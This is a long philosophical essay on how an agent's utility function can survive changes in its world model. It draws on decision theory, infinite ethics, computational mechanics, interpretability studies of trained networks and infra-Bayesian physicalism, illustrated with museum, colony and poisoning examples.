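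The sure thing principle, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, seems to rule this out. Under this principle, if people cannot influence whether something happens, and should choose A if it does and A if it doesn't, then they should choose A. Extended to every number the box might contain, the principle implies that Methuselah should take the certain years, which contradicts dominance.

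An agent that maximises expected value would prefer the gamble once it knew the number, because a 10 percent chance of 1,500 years is worth 150. It would also prefer the gamble beforehand if the number came from a distribution with a finite average. With the Cauchy distribution, both options have undefined expected values until the number is known, so the agent has no preference before then. If value has no upper limit, such an agent must also accept fanaticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fanatical agents face a similar difficulty with more exotic gambles, because they must prefer some of these gambles to every one of their possible outcomes. The argument from distant events is still disputed, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends it against objections by Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

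### Distant agents who reason alike

The remaining assumption about *y* was that the agent's choice is no evidence about it. This may be false if someone the agent cannot affect thinks much as the agent does.

Suppose a civilisation beyond the horizon wants old paintings preserved everywhere, and people here want animals everywhere to be free of suffering. Each side can act on the other's wish in its own region, giving up 2 units of value to produce 5 for the other. They will never communicate, but they reason so similarly that if people here help, they should think it 80 percent likely that the distant civilisation does too, and if they refuse, only 20 percent likely.

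Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the probabilities of outcomes given that the agent takes it. Helping is then worth −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2 and refusing 0.2 × 5 = 1, so people here should help. In "Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making" (2017), Caspar Oesterheld similarly argued that agents in a large enough universe have reason to consider the values of others who reason as they do, however far away.

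Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about. The distant civilisation has some probability *q* of helping, which nothing done here can change. Helping is worth 5*q* − 2 and refusing is worth 5*q*, so the 5*q* cancels and refusing is better by 2. A causal theorist would say that the evidential calculation counts the distant civilisation's help as a benefit of helping here, when helping here is only evidence of it.

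The evidential theorist can answer that if both civilisations follow evidential theory and help, each gains 3, whereas if both follow causal theory and refuse, neither gains anything. The causal theorist agrees that it would be better if both helped, but points out that neither side can choose for both. The 80 and 20 percent figures are also open to doubt, because people who have already examined their own motives may learn little more from what they finally do. If the two probabilities differ by less than 40 percentage points, evidential theory no longer favours helping.

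The predictive quotient puts the distant civilisation's help and its refusal in the same class. An agent that uses a fixed average for that class always refuses, which is the causal theorist's answer. An evidential agent needs a separate average for each action, as the curator did when deciding about the guard.

### Infinite totals

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) argues that the universe is probably infinite and contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. If so, K isn't finite and the cancellation proof fails. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves the total unchanged, and if there is infinite good and infinite bad, their net total is undefined. Neither feeding the starving nor causing a famine would then change the value of the world. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. It affects even an agent who is unsure whether the universe is infinite,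 because any probability above zero makes the expected totals infinite or undefined.

Dropping facts that no action can change seems to solve the problem of undefined totals. Bostrom considers a causal approach, on which people should maximise the expected value of the changes they cause rather than the expected value of the world. He imagines an endless line of people whose welfare alternates between 1 and −1, and somebody who can raise one person from 1 to 2. Total welfare is undefined either way, but the change is worth 1, so the causal approach recommends it.

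Bostrom has several objections to this approach:

- People would have a duty to do good even when they were certain that it would not make the world as a whole any better. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that actions are right because they improve the world.
- Relativity suggests that people can affect only a finite region, but relativity might be wrong. If there is any chance that an action affects infinitely many people, the expected value of its effects can be undefined, and the paralysis returns.
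- One could stipulate that only events within reach of a light signal count. But if faster-than-light influence turned out to be possible, it would surely be wrong to ignore the people it affected.
- Even with light as the fastest signal, an action could affect infinitely many people in some models of the universe, such as a spatially infinite one that goes through endless cycles.

He also discusses rules that compare worlds place by place, which amounts to subtracting before adding. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed such a rule for two worlds that contain the same places. One world is better if any finite set of places can be enlarged to another finite set in which that world has the higher total and keeps it however many further places one adds. In the endless line, helping raises the total by 1 in any finite set that includes the person who benefits, so it makes the world better.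 Everyone else cancels, as in the original proof, and no physical limit on the agent's reach is needed.

This rule gives no answer when each world is better than the other in infinitely many places. Evidential decision theory creates such cases. *On infinite ethics* describes someone deciding whether to spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family vacation, in a universe where infinitely many similar people face similar choices. If donating is strong evidence that the others donate too, the donor must weigh infinitely many lives saved against infinitely many vacations lost.

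Another repair that Bostrom examines compares actions first by how they change the chances of infinite good and infinite bad, then breaks ties by which action would be best if the universe were finite. This rule usually gives sensible results but is fanatical, since it would justify destroying a million human species to raise the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001 percent. Place-by-place comparison avoids paralysis in everyday cases with a less serious drawback, which is that it leaves some choices undecided.

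### Facts that settle no choice

If none of these complications arises, v cancels from every choice the agent will ever make, and an agent with the utility function U = u + v will always act like an agent with u alone. The two agents still disagree about which histories are better. Under U, the aunt's murder made the past worse by 100, while under u it made no difference.

People's emotions often depend on differences of this kind. A mother watches her son leave on a ship bound for a place beyond the horizon. In time he will be too far away for her to help or hear from him, but she can still hope that he is well. If she valued his flourishing and his suffering equally, she would have nothing to hope for. Gratitude and regret can depend on such differences too. A family may owe its existence to a stranger who pulled a child out of a river two centuries ago, or the child may have climbed out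 alone. A driver who hit something on a dark road forty years ago may never learn whether it was a person or a branch. He can regret driving so fast either way, but he has a death to regret only if he hit a person.

These emotions are caused only by beliefs, so the mother feels the same whether her son thrives or starves. One could conclude that his actual fate is irrelevant, but she hopes that he is well, and feeling reassured would not be a substitute. She would refuse a drug that made her certain he was happy if taking it meant losing her last chance to send him medicine.

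The mother's preference therefore has practical content even after she has run out of ways to act on it, and she may be wrong about having run out. An agent uses its world model to judge what it can affect, and that model can change. If dark energy turns out to be fading, a message to the ship might get through after all. The mother would send one, but an agent that had deleted v would see no reason to. If v really does cancel, keeping it uses only some memory, because it will never alter a decision.

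## How the merged differences depend on the observer

The mother will never find out whether her son is flourishing or suffering beyond the horizon, so her predictive quotient merges the two cases. His quotient keeps them separate because he will know which is true, even though the same laws of physics govern mother and son.

Physicists studying heat face a version of this puzzle. They describe a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and group arrangements of molecules with the same values into one "macrostate". In *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003), Shalizi and Moore ask whether such groupings belong to the gas or to the physicist. They point out that if entropy only measured a person's ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone became ignorant enough about it. But a fluid has no single correct level of description either, because a theory of its overall averages and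 a theory of its local densities can both be accurate.

They conclude that the variables somebody measures and wants to predict depend on the observer. Given those variables, the dynamics alone determine the coarsest grouping of states that predicts them as well as possible and also predicts its own next state.

### One turntable, several quotients

Suppose a turntable in a museum window carries four pictures and makes a quarter turn every minute, so they face the street in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Only picture 1 has a gold frame. Pictures 1 and 3 are portraits, and 2 and 4 are landscapes. The state is the number of the picture now facing the street.

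| What the observer can see | When the observer looks | Classes of the quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the frame is gold | Every minute | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| Whether the frame is gold | Every two minutes | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| Whether the frame is gold | Every four minutes | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| Whether the frame is gold | Once more, a minute from now | {4}, {1, 2, 3} |
| Whether it is a portrait or a landscape | Every minute | {1, 3}, {2, 4} |

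Someone who checks for gold every minute gets only two possible readings but needs all four states, because the wait until the gold frame returns is different in each. Someone who checks every two minutes will never see gold if they start in state 2 or state 4, so those two states merge.

The observers chose what to look at and when, but the system's dynamics determined which states merged. If the turntable jumped to a random picture every minute, all four states would merge for every observer in the table. Shalizi and Moore write that nature has "no preferred questions" but has a definite answer to every question. In their physical example, somebody measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between measurements that the last reading doesn't help predict the next, and every state falls into one class. In a magnet, by contrast, the response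 depends on earlier magnetic fields as well as the present one, so the observer has to remember those fields or measure the magnetisation too.

Suppose the museum's director assigns 10 to state 1 and 0 to the others. This utility function is unchanged in the first three rows, where state 1 has a class to itself. For the observer who sees only portraits and landscapes, states 1 and 3 both get their average, 5.

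### How partitions combine

A partition, like a quotient, divides a set of states into non-overlapping classes. One partition refines another if each of its classes lies inside a class of the other. In the table, the partition from looking for gold every minute refines the one from looking every two minutes, which refines the one from looking every four. A utility function that survives on a partition also survives on every refinement of it, since we can give each smaller class the number of the larger class that contains it.

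Two partitions can also be incomparable, meaning that neither refines the other. Suppose a museum picture is either the original or a copy in slightly different pigments. Its frame is either oak or a plastic imitation. A person can recognise the frame by touch but can't see the difference in pigment. A scanner can measure the pigment but can't distinguish the frames. The four states are:

- A: the original in oak
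- B: the original in plastic
- C: the copy in oak
- D: the copy in plastic

The person can tell A from B but not from C, while the scanner can tell A from C but not from B. The common refinement of their partitions groups two states together only if both partitions do. The common coarsening is the finest partition that both partitions refine.

Let the curator value the original at 8 and an oak frame at 2, which gives A, B, C and D utilities of 10, 8, 2 and 0. If the four states are equally likely, the class averages and the loss (the variance within classes) are:

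| Partition | Classes | Average utilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | {A, C}, {B, D} | 6, 4 | 16 |
| Scanner | {A, B}, {C, D} | 9, 1 | 1 |
| Common refinement | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 10, 8, 2, 0 | 0 |
| Common coarsening | {A, B, C, D} | 5 | 17 |

The common coarsening keeps nothing here, even though the person and the scanner can both tell A from D. The person merges A with C, and the scanner merges C with D, so any partition coarser than both has to put all three together. B joins them because the person merges it with D. A designer who built a translation only from classes that respect both partitions would therefore lose more than by using either one. (If the wall could also be empty, and both could detect that, the empty wall would keep its own class.)

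The common refinement keeps every difference that either observer can detect alone, but the two observers may detect more by comparing readings. In the three-bit example of the burned diary, suppose the states distinguish only a confession from a blank page. An observer who sees only the smoke or only the air cannot tell these two states apart, so each observer puts them in a single class, and so does the common refinement. With both readings, however, the observers can tell whether the diary held a confession.

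### People and machines

A machine with finer sensors can distinguish an original from an imperfect copy when no person could. This helps the curator, who already thought of them as two states, because the machine's quotient has a class for each. If the sensors also detect differences she doesn't care about, such as between two batches of the same pigment, she can assign both classes the same utility.

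An AI system can also merge cases that a person can distinguish. Suppose a nurse can tell by holding a patient's hand whether he is frightened, but the notes read "slept well" either way. A system that learns only to predict hospital records merges the two cases unless fear affects later records, for example through a faster pulse. If the cases are merged, translating the nurse's utility function onto that system's quotient would erase a difference she can observe.

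Learning from text alone need not be this limiting. People write a lot about what they touch and remember, and a text predictor has to keep any difference that changes what somebody later writes. It loses what people notice but never record, just as an image model loses what does not show in a picture. A museum attendant may see a thief swap the painting and tell nobody. While the attendant remembers the swap, the attendant's quotient can separate two histories that a system trained on the museum's photographs merges.

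Even among observers with the same senses, position and lifespan affect which differences are merged. A tourist who leaves tomorrow merges two paintings that a laboratory test will distinguish next year, while the conservator keeps them apart. People at home merge the settlers' possible fates, and the settlers in time merge peace at home with war at home, so neither quotient refines the other. Comparing a thriving colony with a dead one by what the settlers observe requires an extra convention that the absence of observations counts as a reading, since a dead colony has nobody to observe anything.

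### What trained networks keep

So far each observer has had the exact quotient for its observations. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) describes an idealised agent that builds the smallest optimal predictor of its surroundings, and also considers agents with a mistaken model. Training a neural network guarantees neither the right model nor the smallest one, so researchers have looked inside trained networks to see which differences they keep.

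In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol produced by small machines with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a machine would track the belief state, the probability of each hidden state. The researchers could calculate these probabilities from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, with a linear formula.

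One of the machines gives rise to 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol but different later ones. The training objective scored only next-symbol predictions, yet the network represented these belief states differently. Distances between belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-symbol predictions.

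Large language models do something similar with patterns they first see in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state machines, 30 of them newly designed. A linear formula applied to the activations at the best layer recovered 83 to 99 percent of the variation in the belief states. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, so the models were using this information. But their outputs did not make full use of it. One model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses only the last four letters or so. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a network trained on ordinary-looking text with a planted hidden variable also tracked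 the ideal belief, with added noise.

Whether a network keeps more than the minimal predictive states depends on how precisely its states are compared. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, a transformer language model gives different activations to any two different prompts with probability one. The paper also reports no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to the model's output probabilities. By the strict definition, then, a language model's own forecasts merge no prompts, though many of the differences must be tiny. For example, the causal state drops the third flip of a fair coin at once, but that flip would still affect the model's activations as long as it remained in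 the prompt.

Storing more detail does not always improve prediction. In a controlled test from *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026), a representation with eight states predicted no better than one with four, and using four cut the stored information about the past by 23 percent. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied walks on a grid that must end at a given place after 20 steps. The best forecast depends only on the time and the walker's position. Transformers discarded the order of earlier moves almost immediately but kept the position, even where three positions had the same next-step probabilities. Recurrent networks, which update a running memory, predicted equally well but mixed the position with other information. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions while storing the same facts in very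 different forms.

There is also evidence that networks keep less. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the board game Othello, then gave them small new tasks and examined how they generalised. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal, even though those boards can lead to different games later. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, but after further training to predict forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

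These results are compatible, because a distinction can be present in the activations without affecting how the network generalises or acts. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a distinction was present and whether the network used it. They first trained networks to predict processes with two hidden variables, then trained them further on a task in which only one of the variables mattered. After further training on example answers, the part of the irrelevant variable that affects the next symbol could still be recovered by a linear formula 98 percent as well as before, but the networks' decisions had only 15 percent of their earlier sensitivity to that variable. Training that penalised departures from the original network preserved the decisions' sensitivity to it as well. Nearly complete erasure required 50,000 steps with strong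 weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters, and affected only information that neither the reward nor the next-symbol prediction needed.

Suppose a painting's origin stops affecting an AI system's decisions. The system could still retain information about which painting is the copy. A designer who inferred the system's states from its decisions would merge the original with the copy, but one who examined its activations could give them separate utilities. This is possible only if the painting's origin affected the system's input, because the activations can't be used to distinguish histories that produce identical inputs.

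### Whether different observers converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. If this is true, the quotients of different AI systems might become more alike without anyone's effort. The theorem about natural latents requires two agents to agree on certain probabilities, and these might become more alike too.

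Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the evidence by comparing the similarity scores with scores for randomly paired inputs, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). The trend towards greater overall similarity in larger networks mostly disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that this agreement is fine-grained. The original study compared 1,024 pairs of images and texts. With more data, the agreement collapses unless more distant items also count as neighbours.

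The remaining agreement has a more ordinary explanation in the shared origin of the data. Cameras record the light that human eyes can see, and people point them at things that interest people. Much of what people write is about the same things. Two networks that learn from this material will probably both distinguish dogs from chairs, whether or not a very different observer would. *Reality and Practice* adds that the mathematics behind the hypothesis identifies only a statistic of which things occur together in the data, and that calling this a model of reality is a further philosophical step. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, likewise reject the idea of universal representations. (An *Umwelt* is the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it.)

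A defender can reply that convergence should emerge as training data include more satellite images, medical scans and other measurements. Such data would widen the agreement, but people also design the instruments that collect them and decide where to point them. Envisioning's *platonic representation hypothesis* describes a 2025 comparison of nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models agreed on examples similar to their training data, but on examples very different from it, most models' representations lost nearly all their information. So it is reasonable to expect systems trained on human text and pictures to share many human distinctions, but not to expect the same of a system trained on particle detector readings.

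### Pooling every observer

One might try to avoid choosing an observer by pooling them all. Two histories would then share a class only if every member has the same observation probabilities in both. This common refinement compares each member's probabilities separately, so nobody has to collect the observations in one place, which would be impossible for people on opposite sides of a horizon. The pool has to count everything its members observe during their lives, including observations already made. Otherwise the victim of a sealed torture box would drop out of the calculation at death.

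Which differences are merged depends on who belongs to the pool. In the table, automatic machines that nobody watches are assumed to replace the sleeping woman and exchange the paintings. "Merged" means that the pool's quotient loses the difference.

| Difference | Everyone on Earth from now on | Everyone who ever lives, anywhere | A possible instrument at every place and time |
|---|---|---|---|
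| Settlers beyond the horizon flourish or suffer | Merged | Kept | Kept |
| The nephew poisoned his aunt or she died of a fever | Merged | Kept | Kept |
| A perfect replica replaced a sleeping woman or she slept on | Merged | Merged | Kept |
| A machine exchanged the paintings or left them alone | Merged | Merged | Kept |
| One half or the other of the split ring is the original | Merged | Merged | Merged |

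If we pool the observations of everyone who ever lives and count feelings as observations, differences in whether somebody suffers remain distinguishable, because the victim is an observer too. This might satisfy someone who thinks that only experiences matter, but it would not satisfy the curator. It also would not satisfy anyone who thinks that the sleeping woman died, because nobody in the pool, including her, observed anything unusual.

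Someone also has to decide who counts as an observer. If cattle don't count, the translation merges a calm death in a slaughterhouse with a terrified one whenever no person sees or records the difference. Including cattle settles a moral question before the translation begins, and the same question arises for AI systems that may have experiences.

If we imagine an instrument at every place and time, the quotient no longer depends on who happens to be alive, and it no longer merges any difference that some physical measurement could have shown. It still merges the two halves of the ring, and it would merge any differences in experience without a physical difference, if such differences exist. But it hardly compresses the world any more. By Shalizi and Moore's figures, specifying the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, while specifying its exact microscopic state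 takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits.

Even when the instruments are imaginary, somebody has to choose which ones to include in the pool, because some quantum measurements exclude others. For example, an instrument that records which path an atom took destroys the interference pattern that another instrument could have detected, so no single experiment could include both.

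## Ways to keep the merged differences, and their costs

Instead of pooling observers, one can leave the observer alone and change what a translation has to preserve.

### Grouping states by what they are worth

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, researchers often group states in a way that preserves rewards. *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) requires states in the same class to have the same immediate reward and to lead to each class with the same probability. In the paper's example, an agent moves through a grid towards a reward, and only the agent's column determines how many steps away the reward is, so each column forms a single class. Computer scientists call this relation between states bisimulation, and Givan, Dean and Greig gave it a standard treatment in 2003.

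*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) had already described an algorithm that starts from any partition and splits its classes only as far as the condition on transitions requires. A designer can preserve a utility function by starting from classes whose members share both an observation and a utility.

Suppose the curator gives 10 to the original on the wall, 2 to the copy on the wall and 0 to either picture in storage. The starting partition has three classes, because the two storage states look alike and are worth the same. But the stored original returns to the wall the next day with probability 0.1, while the stored copy never leads to the class worth 10, so the algorithm splits the two storage states and keeps all four states. If the model also recorded whether the frame has an invisible scratch, it would have eight states. The scratch affects neither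 the view nor the value, so the algorithm would reduce them to four.

The colony's founder keeps her distinctions in the same way. A sound hull and a cracked one give the settlers different chances of thriving, so the two hulls stay in separate classes even if no message could ever reveal the crack.

The poisoning is less straightforward because its utility of −100 belongs to 1826. A model that starts in 1826 counts the −100 then, so it can later merge the poisoning with the fever without changing the total. But if the model starts today, it merges them and never counts the −100. Keeping the difference would require including what happened to the aunt in each present state, with a utility attached.

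Walsh, Li and Littman compare bisimulation with four looser groupings in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The loosest groups two states whenever the same action is best in both, and it is the only one of the five with which planning can go wrong. In their example, a state consists of a colour, a counter and two coordinates. Preserving the value of every action under the best plan requires the colour and both coordinates, while preserving only the best action and its value requires just the coordinates. The loosest grouping preserves only the best action and keeps a single coordinate, and a plan based on it can fail. The looser groupings save memory, but finding them usually requires solving the decision problem first.

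All of these methods need utilities for the states of the finer model, which the translation is supposed to supply. A curator who has just adopted a model made of atoms can't start the algorithm until someone specifies which arrangements, or which histories, count as the painter's canvas. De Blanc built his procedure on a loosened form of bisimulation, but he had to leave utility out of the matching because the new model didn't have any yet. Reward-preserving grouping can therefore shrink a model only after the translation is done.

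Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare bisimulation with a relation much like the predictive quotient, which groups states that give each observation sequence the same probability under every sequence of actions. How the two relate depends on how much the agent can observe and in what way. They differ in the curator's case because the painting's origin affects its value but not what anyone sees.

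### Utility on whole histories

A utility function can also apply to the agent's complete history of actions and observations, instead of to a compressed state. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, which originally maximises a sum of rewards, so that it can maximise any continuous utility function on these histories.

This rescues past facts that the agent observed, such as the third coin flip, the lamp's red flash or, for the nephew, the poisoning.

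It doesn't help when the curator never saw the exchange, because her history is the same whether or not the exchange happened. It also doesn't help a historian who has no evidence about the aunt.

The colony falls in between. The founder's history includes her own actions, so a utility function on histories can give 60 to launching a ship with a workshop and 30 to launching a plain one. But calculating those numbers requires a model in which colonies thrive or die. Once the ship is silent, the founder's history is the same whether the settlers thrive or die, so both outcomes get the same number.

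Keeping the merged differences takes memory, since a record of *n* coin flips takes *n* bits and the causal state takes none. It also requires continuity, which means that the future can change a history's utility by less and less as the history grows longer. A preference that the lamp should never go out is not continuous if it gives 1 to a lamp that burns forever and 0 to any other, because the future can still change the utility from 1 to 0 however long the lamp has burned. A utility function that counts each lit day half as much as the day before would be continuous.

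Wyeth and Hutter show that without continuity, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent earns a reward only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting from step 10 to step 100 raises the reward from 0.9 to 0.99, and waiting one more step always raises it further, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

Someone also has to decide how to value a history that stops. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior make no predictions after a certain point, which one can interpret as either the agent's death or a gap in its knowledge. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the history. Each step counts half as much as the one before. If an ended history earns nothing more, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing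 the risky one is worth 2/3. If the agent instead assumes that the history continues in the worst possible way, every missing step still gives a reward of at least 1. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, more than the safe one.

### Why retrodicting the past does not help

Computational mechanics has a construction that looks better suited to past facts. In *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present*, Ellison, Mahoney and Crutchfield (2009) reverse the grouping by putting two futures together if both give the same probabilities for the past. They call the resulting classes retrodictive causal states. Their bidirectional machine tracks both the predictive state and the retrodictive state.

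Ellison and colleagues prove that predicting a process and retrodicting it can require different amounts of information. The block-printing machine has three predictive states, with an entropy of 1.522 bits, and four retrodictive states, with an entropy of 1.846 bits. The two sets of states share 1.246 bits, the excess entropy, so their joint entropy is 2.122 bits.

Even so, the pair can't distinguish an unseen exchange of paintings from an ordinary night, because the machine is built only from the observer's sequence of observations, and that sequence is the same in both cases.

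It also drops facts that the observer did see. Future flips of a fair coin carry no information about earlier ones, so every future belongs to the same retrodictive state and the pair has an entropy of zero. The third flip is lost again, because a retrodictive state contains only the information that the future carries about the past and so omits any fact that leaves no trace.

### Utility on hidden variables

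For the unseen exchange to affect utility, the utility function must apply to the painting itself, which is a hidden variable in the agent's model. Hibbard built his agent this way. Its designers can't know in advance which variables its model will contain, so they write a specification, and the agent searches its learned model for something that matches it.

Hibbard's example has two sensors, each either on or off, whose readings repeat in a cycle of seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce such a cycle alone. The shortest model that fits has a third variable, which can be specified as "the environment variable that is not observed". Hibbard checked this with a program that tested 1,458 candidate models. Only one set of rules fitted, apart from a version with two inputs swapped.

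No observation forces the curator to include the painting's origin in the same way. Hibbard's agent adopts the single program *q* with the highest value of

P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|),

where *h* is the agent's history and |*q*| is the program's length. If the history contained only the lamp above the door, a program with a lamp and no painting would win. The specification "the canvas the painter worked on" would then match nothing, and Hibbard says that such an agent either fails or keeps searching. A real curator is better off, since the laws that explain the rest of the museum imply that the canvas behind the door has some history. They don't settle which one.

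A prior therefore has to choose between models that predict equally well. Suppose one model gives a thief a 10 percent chance of swapping the painting and another gives 1 percent, and both predict the same white lamp. The guard costs 0.5 and prevents nine exchanges in ten, so the protection is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.09 in the second. With a prior probability *w* for the first model, it is worth

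0.9*w* + 0.09(1 − *w*) = 0.09 + 0.81*w*,

so the curator should hire the guard only if *w* is above about 51 percent. The lamp will never change *w*.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much can depend on such a choice. It gives two universal priors, of the kind AIXI uses, under which AIXI misbehaves drastically. AIXI also keeps the bias of its prior indefinitely, because it doesn't explore enough. More exploration could correct some of that bias, but the curator couldn't learn from any amount of exploration how often thieves make exchanges that leave no trace.

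### Utility on what the universe computes

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to find something that all world models have in common. They attach value to the computations the universe carries out, whatever the material. Roughly, the universe carries out a computation if its physical state depends on the answer. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post on the same theory, arranging 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid is one way the universe can compute 7 × 9.

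This approach lets the settlers' lives count, because the universe computes how they go whether or not a signal ever reaches home. A past wrong can count too, since the theory allows a physical universe to be a timeless description of everything that exists. According to the later post, because every such agent's utility function has the same domain, it is easy to define when two agents have the same utility function.

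Someone still has to write the program that defines a painter's canvas. Kosoy and Appel make this point about diamond, which one can define by its chemical properties or its quantum-mechanical structure. Kosoy and Appel think neither definition is uniquely right, and the two may agree in our universe but disagree in others. The theory also counts an exact repetition of an experience only once, so an agent that valued experiences alone would have no reason to mind the replacement of the sleeping woman. To keep the curator's preference, the utility function has to apply to the physical history in which the thief swaps the canvases.

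The original theory has a more serious drawback, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle: carrying out more computations can never make the world worse. Creating another world with no causal connection to this one can then never be a net loss, however miserable its inhabitants. Suppose a founder can launch a ship at a loss of 20, with an even chance of creating a happy colony worth 100 or a miserable one worth −100. The expected value of launching is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 − 20 = −20, so she should stay at home, which is worth 0. But under the monotonicity principle, having no colony can't rank above having a miserable one. Staying at home is then worth at most −100, which is less than −20, so she launches the ship.

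Kosoy and Appel find this odd and offer several responses. One is that humans are not perfect physicalists. Another is to accept the consequence, which they expect to cause few problems in practice because an agent would rarely have to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* is more critical of discounting copies. Infra-Bayesian agents prepare for the worst that their knowledge allows, which could include countless copies of every possible torture hidden inside particles. If further copies of the same suffering matter less and less, torturing one more person adds almost nothing, so the agent would do it to give a child an ice cream. One reply in the comments is that this follows only if the agent can't rule out any simulation, whatever it contains.

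The later post removes the principle. It starts from the possibilities that fit a hypothesis and in which the universe computes no more than necessary, so a miserable colony can count as worse than no colony. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix and expected it to make learning harder, because an agent's conclusions might become inconsistent as it learned about the world in finer detail.

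### An average for each action

The least demanding remedy is to merge the two cases and store an average utility for each action. Suppose a museum has 20 closed rooms, each containing an original or a copy, which makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If the curator values each painting separately, 20 averages are enough, even if the same gang might rob several rooms. Posting a guard at one door changes one of the averages.

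In the poisoning case, suppose one in a thousand deaths recorded as fever was a murder with a utility of −100. Each death recorded as fever then has an average utility of −0.1, which nobody can now change. If the utility function is additive and the deaths have no evidential link to anybody's choices, it is safe to leave that number out of decisions.

The averages have to come from a model that still contains the merged difference. If an engineer offers the founder a new kind of air filter, she can't value it from the stored numbers for the plain ship and the workshop. She has to work out how the filter would change the settlers' chances.

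It is also hard to recover the separate utilities from an average if the fact turns out to have left a trace. An average of −0.1 could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of murder at −100, or from a one-in-ten chance of neglect at −1. If the nephew's diary turned up in an attic, an agent that had stored only the average wouldn't know what utility to replace it with.

| Remedy | Exchange that nobody saw | Colony that thrives or dies | Poisoning or fever | Main cost |
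|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-preserving grouping | Kept | Kept | Kept if the model covers 1826 or its states include the past | Needs utilities on the finer model first |
| Utility on observed histories | Lost | Fate lost, choice of ship kept | Kept for the nephew, lost for people today | Long records, and some preferences have no best policy |
| Utility on hidden variables | Kept if the model includes the painting's origin | Kept | Kept if the model includes the past | A prior decides what observation can't |
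| Utility on computations | Kept if the utility function covers physical histories | Kept, but in the original theory a miserable colony never ranks below none | Kept if the utility function covers physical histories | The monotonicity principle, or perhaps harder learning |
| Average for each action | Merged, but the guard still adds 0.4 | Merged, but the workshop still adds 30 | Merged at −0.1, whatever anyone does | Needs the finer model for every new action |

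A designer can combine these remedies, but has to assign utilities to the hidden variables first. Reward-preserving grouping can then remove the scratch on the frame, and averages can replace whatever no action will change. If the designer groups states by their predictions first, the painting's origin is lost before anyone can assign it a value.
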